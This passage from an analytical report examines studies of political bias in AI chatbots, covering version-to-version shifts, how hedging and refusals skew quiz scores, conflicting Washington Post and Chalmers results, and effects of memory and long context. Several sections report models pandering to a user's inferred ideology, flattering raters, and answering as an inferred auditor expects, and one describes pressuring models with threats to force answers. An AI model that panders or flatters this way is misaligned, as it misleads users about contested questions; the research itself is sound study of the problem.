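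| GPT-4o | | −0.4 / −3.2 | −1.86 / −4.57 | −2.15 / −4.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | | −6.2 / −6.3 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | | | −3.65 / −5.20 | −3.34 / −5.77 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, since the methods differ so much. Even so, on the economic axis most columns show a move towards the centre after GPT-3.5, and every column with a GPT-5 model shows a move to the left after GPT-4o. Someone who compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 will therefore report a shift to the right, and someone who compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 will report a shift to the left. A reader's comment on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* fits this pattern. It puts the newer GPT-5.6 furthest left of all models on the Political Compass and GPT-4o among the most moderate. (A forum comment is weak evidence, of course.)

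Language can matter as much as the version. Switching from English to Spanish moved GPT-3.5 about one point to the right economically, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 in English. GPT-4o looks like a step to the right from GPT-3.5 in English, but a step to the left in Spanish.

Both studies have features that could exaggerate a shift. Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged results over six roles, and in five of them they told the model to answer as a follower of an Argentine political tradition, such as Peronism. A version that plays these roles better could get a different average even if its ordinary answers were the same. Versions can differ in this ability. Weber and colleagues found that GPT-4 could play all four political roles they assigned, while GPT-3.5 landed in the wrong part of the chart for three of them. In the essay study, GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o,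 and it ran at a temperature of 1 while the others ran at zero.

### How hedging can look like a move to the right

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 political questions, such as whether the state should require photo ID at the polls. Each left-leaning answer scores −1, a neutral answer 0 and a right-leaning answer +1. In January the chatbot gives 60 left-leaning, 20 neutral and 20 right-leaning answers. The table shows two possible results for June.

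| Month | Left | Neutral | Right | Average | Left share of answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.40 | 75% |
| June, if it hedges more | 30 | 60 | 10 | −0.20 | 75% |
| June, if its positions change | 50 | 20 | 30 | −0.20 | 62.5% |

In both June results the average has moved from −0.40 to −0.20. In the first, the chatbot simply stopped taking a side on half the questions where it used to take one, and it has no new right-leaning answers at all. In the second, ten answers went from left to right. The average can't distinguish these cases because it is a product of two quantities:

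average = (share of answers that take a side) × (average among those answers)

The average score is the share of answers that take a side multiplied by the average slant of those answers, where negative numbers mean left-leaning. In January it is 0.8 × −0.5, or −0.4. In June it is −0.2, either because the chatbot hedges more (0.4 × −0.5) or because the sides it takes are less left-leaning overall (0.8 × −0.25). Users get less slanted answers overall in both cases, but only the second involves more support for right-wing positions. More hedging always pulls the average towards zero, so it makes a left-leaning chatbot seem to move right and a right-leaning one seem to move left.

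Nogueira and colleagues found a small rightward shift and more hedging in the same answers, so the hedging could explain some or all of the shift. To show whether it does, they would need to report how many of the answers that took a side leaned left and how many leaned right.

A model's score can also change because its answers become milder or stronger, since the Political Compass weights each answer by its strength. Weber and colleagues found that "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" together fell from 31 percent of answers with GPT-3.5 to 3 percent with GPT-4, while the total share of agreement, strong or mild, was 37 percent for both. GPT-4 may therefore have scored closer to the centre largely because it chose milder options. However, these percentages seem to include runs in which the models were assigned roles, so they don't show how much milder answers contributed to the shift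 when no role was assigned.

On the Political Compass, hedging doesn't even lead to the centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give the scoring formulas:

economic score = (sum of economic points)/8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points)/19.5 + 2.41

If a researcher counts every neutral answer or refusal as zero points, a model that never takes a side scores 0.38 (slightly right-wing) and 2.41 (fairly authoritarian). Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report these scores, rounded to 0.4 and 2.4, for both Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two models with real positions would be unlikely to get the same scores, so almost all of their essays were probably neutral or refusals.

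This also casts doubt on the leftward shift in the essay study. GPT-4 scored −0.6 and −0.5 in that study, but −5.40 and −4.73 when Weber and colleagues made it choose an option. The gap suggests that many of its essays were neutral. If GPT-5-mini writes fewer neutral essays than GPT-4o did, it will score further left even if both models would choose the same options in the quiz.

### A week of more neutral answers from Claude

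In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) recorded a change of this kind in ordinary chat apps. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). On average, every configuration rated the Obama and Biden administrations positively and both Trump administrations negatively.

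On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its high effort setting, the average distance of its scores from zero fell from 2.80 to 2.04. The share of zeros rose from 0.3 to 8 percent, and its comments used words of doubt such as "contested" twice as often. At the maximum effort setting, the changes were similar or larger.

Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, so Obama and Biden got less credit and Trump got less blame. Anyone who measured slant by the gap between the Democratic and Republican scores would have seen a clear shift to the right that week, and back to the left on September 22, when the scores returned to normal. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day, but Vasilyev does not know what caused the episode, and the published system prompt had not changed.

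A similar change at Mistral, a French AI company, lasted for the rest of the study. After the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product on September 27, the average size of the scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed near that level. The chatbot's stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92. The interface showed little sign of the switch, except that one option was renamed and another disappeared a day later.

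### Have chatbots followed the change of government?

Researchers can remove most hedging from the scores by insisting on an answer. In 2025, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew quiz for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They asked each question three times in new chats and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick an option. They then compared the results with those the researcher David Rozado got with the same wording in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

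They found no meaningful move to the right in the mainstream chatbots, except xAI's Grok. This is better evidence about positions than an average that counts neutral answers as zero. But with only three tries per question, the test could easily have missed a shift as small as the one Nogueira and colleagues describe.

Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The New York Times had earlier compared the May and July 2025 versions of Grok and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. Because the shift was concentrated in certain subjects, it could show up clearly on one quiz but only slightly on another with different questions.

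The Brookings researchers also saw a large increase in refusals from one version of Claude to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer and added context about the debate. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025, refused far more often, even when pressed. Sometimes it picked an option but said the choice was arbitrary. A quiz score for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore mean very little, and comparing the two versions can't show whether the model's positions moved. The same applies to Google's Gemini, which refused consistently.

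### Where the studies agree

The studies agree more on where the models stand politically than on which way they are moving. When mainstream models take a side in these tests, they mostly come out left of centre. Liu, Panwang and Gu reported a clear shift to the right in ChatGPT, and Aksoy and colleagues found newer versions less left-leaning, but Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in any mainstream chatbot except Grok. There is stronger evidence that some newer versions hedge or refuse more, or choose milder answers, because it comes from weekly questions, quizzes and chat apps. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's GPT-5 models show 30 percent less bias than earlier ones. Its measure includes personal opinions, lopsided coverage and charged language, so the result doesn't show whether the models moved left or right.

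No general trend to the right or the left has been established. The case for a leftward move with GPT-5 rests on tests that mix positions with role-play or neutral essays, and Aksoy and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. All the comparisons between versions predate GPT-6 Astra.

### Which causes can the studies tell apart?

Researchers have proposed new training data, post-training, company policy and user feedback as causes of political shifts between versions. These causes overlap, because company policy and user feedback mostly affect a model's weights through post-training.

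Tests of dated snapshots through an endpoint, such as Weber and colleagues', rule out the chat app's memory and system prompt as causes of different answers. Any remaining difference comes from the models themselves, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in both training data and post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Hedrih reports that Liu, Panwang and Gu described the shifts they found as "not directly linked to changes in training datasets". Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published those datasets, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not isolate every outside influence.

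In Nogueira and colleagues' study, if answers change when a new version comes out, the cause is more likely to be something in the release than that week's news. But a release can bring new data, new post-training and new instructions all at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed the answers. The questions also came from changes in regulation, so a newer model may answer differently simply because its training data includes a rule that the older model's data didn't.

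Researchers can separate the effects of different training stages by training models themselves. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances throughout post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, had the most influence. Later training on preferences could also have a large effect, depending on the method. When the researchers trained models to prefer opposing stances on abortion, the probability of such a stance rose by 0.68 with one method, 0.35 with another and only 0.07 with a third.

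New training data can also shift a model's politics, especially if other models wrote it. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which each generation of models learned from political tweets written by earlier generations. The share of neutral tweets grew, and the researchers found signs of a separate pull towards left-wing content. When results are averaged, each effect can partly hide the other.

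Grok provides the strongest evidence of a deliberate change by a company. In July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, its owner, Elon Musk, apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates instead. This shows that Musk wanted a different answer to one question, but not how much of Grok's wider shift was intentional.

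None of these studies tested the effect of user feedback separately. The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 shows that ratings can make a model more flattering, but a flattering model agrees with left-wing and right-wing users alike. Ratings would push a model left or right only if the raters leaned that way or preferred one side's answers for some other reason. Testing this in ChatGPT would require the versions from before and after each stage of training, which only OpenAI has.

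## How balanced are political answers now, and why do tests disagree?

When they can answer at length, leading chatbots usually present both sides of a political dispute, but most still lean somewhat left by American standards. How balanced they look depends heavily on the test, and two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other about ChatGPT.

In June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90 percent. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, analysed about 148,000 texts on Swedish issues. It found that GPT wrote the most balanced texts of six models and that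 only Grok clearly differed from the others politically.

| | Washington Post | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published June 26, 2026 | Texts collected July 30 to August 12, 2026 |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest |
| Subject | 30 American political questions | 107 Swedish policy issues |
| Task | Answer the question | 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a policy brief or a tweet |
| Length | At most 30 words | At most 1,024 tokens |
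| Scorer | A reporter | An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What the scorer looked for | Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments | Support for the proposal or opposition to it |

The next table compares the five model families that both teams tested. The Post's percentages come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Chalmers columns cover only prompts that did not ask for a particular side. They show the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral, or supported the proposal without mentioning any objection.

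| Model family | Post: only left-leaning arguments | Chalmers: mostly neutral texts | Chalmers: mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% of answers | 77 of 107 issues | 2 of 107 issues |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Claude | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Gemini | 7% | 43 | 27 |

GPT therefore comes last for balance in one test and first in the other. The model version might seem an obvious explanation, since only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 appear in both tests. The Chalmers team also reached GPT through an alias. If that alias led to OpenAI's own chat-latest, the model behind it changed on August 6, in the middle of the collection. But GPT-5.5 can produce either result by itself, as a rerun of the Post's test showed. (Neither test covers the newer GPT-6 Astra.)

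### The instructions behind the 80 percent

The Post sent its questions to endpoints with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The prompt also told the models not to write in the first person or "give the essay a title". The forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, written after the Post's article, describes a rerun with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that removed these conditions in stages.

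| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81 percent of the time, which is much closer to the Chalmers result. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. But the rerun got similar figures with the Post's prompt, so the 80 percent appears to be a real result for an unusual kind of request.

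A 30-word limit leaves about 15 words for each side. That is tight, but Gemini covered both sides in 28 of its 30 answers, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. It does show what a model leaves out when space is short. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a one-sentence answer about the death penalty may well get only the case against it.

Removing the other instructions cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by another 28 percentage points. Further experiments suggested that the sentence about the title was responsible, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side, but the differences were within the margin of error. The Chalmers tasks included many essays, and GPT's texts were still mostly neutral. But Bruinsma and colleagues have not reported results for each type of task, so the essays may have been less balanced than the rest.

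The choice of questions also raised the Post's figure. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and opposing this counted as left-leaning. Most Republicans presumably oppose it too. The rerun kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions passed. The other 11 had produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers.

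Even after these corrections, GPT-5.5 was not neutral by every definition. AI models rescored the remaining answers by stricter standards, with some checks by hand.

| What counts as slanted | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Gives right-leaning arguments no serious treatment | 21.1% | 0% |
| Is left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
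| Shows any preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |

An answer can describe both sides fairly and still recommend the left-leaning policy. The Post counted arguments, so its test would miss that recommendation. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers were moderate, and only 10.5 percent of all its answers were solidly left-wing.

A different definition of balance can also reverse a ranking. In an undated benchmark from the company Vetto, models talk to simulated users with a range of political views, and many fail by giving way under sustained pressure. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72 percent of scenarios at the first attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30 percent. Gemini may be good at listing two sides in a short answer but bad at staying neutral when a user pushes for agreement.

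### Quizzes that force a choice

The Chalmers team chose writing tasks because of an older objection to political quizzes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that ten of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had told models to choose an option. The quiz has no neutral option, so a model told to choose has to take a side even if it would normally discuss both.

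In January 2024 the researchers gave ten models the quiz without requiring them to choose an option. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the fourth did for only one of the 62 statements. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. When pushed, the GPT-3.5 models chose an option for at least 81 percent of the statements, but the GPT-4 models still almost never did.

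The forced answers also depended on the wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart, and larger than the difference Weber et al. found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Weber and colleagues kept their wording constant, so they did measure a difference between the models, but they might have found a different one with another wording.

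Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and an older Mistral model to write about each statement, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz but mostly disagreed in its own text. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Most of the changes on economic statements were to the right, so the quiz exaggerated these models' economic lean to the left. The writing tasks also told the models to take a clear stance, so their answers might have differed again without that instruction.

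*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass quiz as a consistent way to compare many models, though it accepts that the quiz misses much of what a model would write. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different quizzes. But those quizzes are all multiple-choice, so their results could agree because the format distorts them in similar ways.

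One such distortion may come from what the format suggests about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 poll questions that divide Democrats and Republicans to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only how the person asking was introduced.

| Introduction | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
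|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction had a much larger effect than the Democratic one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models already respond as if the usual quiz prompt came from someone who expects left-leaning answers. When asked which option the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, even with no introduction. Most models also described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

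Part of the asymmetry has a simpler explanation, which is that a model that starts at 75 percent can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. This doesn't explain why one sentence can move a model from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. A score that moves that far is not a fixed property of the model. The Post and Chalmers results could also differ because a request for a letter to the editor may suggest a different sort of person than a bare policy question does, but nobody has tested this with their prompts.

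Writing tasks reduce the problem of artificial questions. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, the method Chalmers adapted, by collecting 3,916 templates from real requests to chatbots, such as "write a blog about". They combined these with 212 issues and three framings to make 2.49 million prompts. In November 2024, eight models each showed a clear tendency on at least 70 percent of the issues, meaning that at least half of a model's texts on an issue gave the same kind of response. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight were closer to Democratic voters' views than to Republican voters' views.

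### What "left" means in Sweden

The Chalmers team used an AI scorer to rate each text from +2, for unqualified support for the proposal, to −2, for unqualified opposition. The scale does not measure whether a text is left-wing or right-wing. Texts supporting "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax" both get positive scores, though the two proposals point in different political directions.

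The researchers placed the models politically by comparing their average scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues. Each party had a score of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue.

distance = average of |model's score − party's score|

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model.

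This measure also works poorly for neutral models. If a model writes only balanced texts and scores zero on every issue, its distance from a party is just the average strength of that party's answers. A party that takes mild and strong positions equally often will be 1.5 away, whatever those positions are. All the distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so a model may come out "closest" to the Social Democrats partly because of how strongly each party answered. The result is especially hard to interpret for GPT, which wrote the most neutral texts.

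The prompts may also have encouraged agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt, although it already asks for one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals under this framing. On average, the five models other than Grok supported introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and also repealing the law on changing legal gender (+0.79). Few people would hold both positions, so the models were probably arguing for whatever proposal the prompt contained.

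The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) is therefore stronger than the evidence. The study shows that GPT often writes neutral texts when it has space, but it can't show that the other models are politically centrist.

The finding about Grok is more secure, because all the models received the same wording. Grok was more conservative than the others on two proposals that point in opposite directions, scoring −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the gender law. It was also much more favourable to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03 for the others). The Post's test fits this on trans rights, where Grok gave only the right-leaning position, but overall Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones.

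How balanced an answer looks also depends on the country it is judged in. The Post counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, but publicly funded healthcare has broad support in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the same models can look closer to the centre there because Swedish politics is further left than American politics. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap this explains.

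In a Danish study, researchers also used national statements, but asked models to take positions on them. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes tests run in February and March 2026 on several model families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The models' answers placed them at the centre or to its left, near parties such as the Social Democrats. This roughly matches the Swedish result, though asking models for positions has the same problems as a quiz.

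### People and machines as judges

Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked the public to judge what counts as "left" instead of defining it themselves. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The Post later used the same questions with nearly the same system prompt but a longer limit on answers.

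On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, and xAI's the second most. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times what they saw in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. In a later run with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was furthest left, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Andrew Hall, one of the researchers.

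These results suggest that the 30-word limit doesn't explain the whole left lean, since people saw one in longer answers too. Democrats also saw it, which strengthens the evidence because they had less reason to object to left-leaning answers. But the judges were all American, and Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually correct answer as biased. The researchers found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, so part of the lean depends on the instructions.

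Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often, so many researchers use AI models as judges. Hall reports that the models' ratings frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, which would exaggerate a left lean. AI judges can also miss bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

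Scoring errors probably don't explain the Post's high figure for GPT-5.5. The newspaper asked every question five times and had an AI model categorise the answers, and the model agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases. But judging the balance of a long Swedish text is harder than spotting a left-leaning argument in 30 words. The accuracy of the AI scorer used by Bruinsma and colleagues is still unknown, because two people have yet to finish scoring the 540 texts prepared for checking it. In *IssueBench*, the best AI scorer mostly confused "only" with "mostly" and almost never mistook support for opposition. If the same holds in Swedish, the check should change the exact counts of one-sided texts more than the contrast between Grok and the other models.

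### Biases that a left-right score misses

The Copenhagen researchers also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers to an election quiz. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance (left), the Moderates (centre) and Liberal Alliance (right) disproportionately often, so an average left-right score could look balanced. But some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. A chatbot that a quiz places near the centre could therefore give bad advice to a supporter of one of those parties.

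Chatbots can also favour whatever policy already exists. In one test, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot says no. If the pause is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the experiment, which University of Waterloo researchers published in October 2026. They wrote 24 scenarios, varied the loss from 1 to 100 percent, and described each plan once as existing and once as new. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots.

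The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70 percent of the time when the plan already existed and 34 percent when it was new. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes the models as 7.5 times more likely to recommend a plan that already existed, but 7.5 is an odds ratio, and the probability only about doubled. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The researchers' figure is probably higher because they compared the two descriptions within each scenario. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

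The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. It was most obvious in policy questions, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

A preference for existing policy can look left-wing or right-wing depending on the law. A chatbot with this preference would seem to lean left when defending an existing environmental rule, but right when advising against introducing the same rule. The Waterloo and Chalmers results also differ on whether chatbots prefer existing policy. Chatbots usually declined to endorse a new plan when a staffer asked for advice, but no model mostly opposed any of the Swedish proposals, many of which would change existing policy. A chatbot has to judge a policy when asked whether to adopt it, but may just help make the case when asked to write about it.

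## How do search, memory and long conversations change political answers?

Most of the tests described so far sent a model a question with little or nothing before it. In everyday use, the context window may also hold passages from web pages, notes from a person's earlier chats and the conversation so far. Any of these can change a political answer, even though the model's weights stay the same.

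### Memory in the 2026 midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives preliminary results from a test of the effect of memory in people's own ChatGPT accounts. The researchers ran the test from October 31 to November 3, 2026, in the final days of the US midterm campaign. They recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first answered a survey about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT.

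A browser extension then sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

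Asking the same question twice in each setting shows how much answers vary even when the setting doesn't change. Suppose two memory-off answers typically differ by 0.5 points, while a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer differ by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 can be due to memory. The measured excess was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

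This figure has no political direction. It could also arise if memory simply made the answers more erratic, because a more variable answer will land further from the memory-off ones on average. (The second memory-on answer lets the researchers check for that.)

Their other main result is that answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party when memory was on. The evidence for this is weaker, with a p-value below 0.05 rather than below 0.001. If the shift is equal for both parties, memory moves the answers a Democrat and a Republican receive about 0.2 standard deviations further apart, or roughly a fifth of one step on the judges' scale.

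The researchers describe the personalised answers as more slanted, but a shift towards the user's party doesn't always increase slant. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean slightly left, the shift moves its answers to Democrats further from neutral and its answers to Republicans closer to it.

The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers seem to differ in what they emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources. The finding on sources is useful because, as Columbia Journalism Review had pointed out, no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news sources chatbots present.

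An effect this small depends heavily on how the judges rate answers. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far left, the error cancels out because it affects memory-on and memory-off answers equally. Errors that depend on an answer's content would not cancel out, such as if memory led ChatGPT to mention a participant's church or trade union and a judge counted the mention itself as slant. This is less likely because participants could hide personal details before sharing an answer and software removed others, but those removals could also have cut some of the most personalised passages.

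Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still access the user's full name and general location, so comparing answers with memory on and off may understate how much it personalises them.

### Stated and inferred politics

In the 2024 election study, Cen and colleagues tested a cruder kind of personalisation by putting sentences such as "I am a Democrat" before the questions. They again used cosine distance to measure how much the answers differed. Every model's answers varied with the stated identity, with Gemini 1.0 Pro varying most and GPT-4 generally varying least. Some of this was ordinary variation, because even answers about the election process differed, but answers about the candidates or the significance of the election differed more.

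GPT-4o's answers changed more with the user's party than with any other trait, such as gender or ethnicity. When the prompt didn't state an identity, its answers were slightly closer to those it gave Republicans than to those it gave Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel's quiz results suggest the opposite about newer models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the closeness of GPT-4o's answers was measured by cosine distance, which also reflects changes in wording and topic that have no political meaning.

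On August 11, 2024, for example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate. The answer for a Democrat described both parties' positions and mentioned that Medicare for All had gained support among progressives. The answer for a Republican began with Republican priorities, such as less government involvement and lower costs, and added health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Neither answer argued for a side, and much of the content was the same. The answers differed mainly in emphasis, as in the Princeton audit.

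Few people state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot can respond to less direct clues. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) notes that models can infer a person's age, education and social position from details such as location and hobbies. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had AI models play users with various political views and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the researchers found consistent pandering to the ideology that the conversation implied.

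Cen told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for a chatbot to start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user shape the conversation from there. The user would then at least know what they had asked for.

### What a long conversation does

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 questions about political issues, such as gun control and banning single-use plastics. Each model then read a long text and answered the questions again. The texts covered 14 topics, half conservative and half progressive, and included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. In another version, the model researched the topic on the web instead. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

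| Model | After reading a long text | After web research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4 changed its stance 27.2 percent of the time after researchers put up to 80,000 words of progressive or conservative text into the conversation. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes this result misleadingly. In it, Geng wrote that the model changed its stance after being "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, although the same article later explains that the effect doesn't require updating the model's weights.

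Grok read the books only within a conversation, so the model itself had not changed. A new chat starts from its original positions unless memory carries something over.

Some answers would have changed without any reading, because answers vary from run to run. The web research results give a rough upper limit for this variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers after research, so chance can explain little of the 13.5 percent it changed after reading. Grok's limit is higher, at 10.8 percent, but still far below the 27.2 percent it changed after reading. Research may have had a smaller effect because the software collected short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

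Geng and colleagues report that the models' positions moved towards the politics of the texts they read. Conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because the models started left of centre and had more room to move right. When the researchers compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text, the effect of conservative texts generally kept growing with length. Progressive texts tended to change an answer early or not at all.

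Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to specific information in the texts. For ten of the questions, they blacked out the sentences most closely related to each one. With three conservative works, Grok changed its answer in 90 percent of cases after reading the full text, and in 83 to 90 percent after they had blacked out between ten and 200 sentences. The answers to these ten questions were clearly much easier to shift than those to the full set. They concluded that the broader framing of a text matters more than its information on the topic.

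That conclusion is only partly convincing for Grok. Given only the 50 most relevant conservative sentences, the model also changed its answer in 90 percent of cases. Those sentences were apparently enough to change the answer, even though the rest of the text could change it without them. The software that chose the sentences may also have missed some relevant ones.

Arguing with a model had a much larger effect than giving it a book. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7 percent of the time after ten rounds of debate with another AI model, and 72.7 percent of the time when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. But these experiments used moral dilemmas and safety questions, on which the two models often disagreed from the start, so the percentages don't show how easily a user could change GPT-5's answers about politics.

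### Who writes the pages that chatbots find?

When web search is on, anyone who can get a page into the search results can influence a chatbot's political answers. These sources matter because chatbots cite so many of them. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 battleground races. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. Accuracy differed substantially between products and between English and Spanish.

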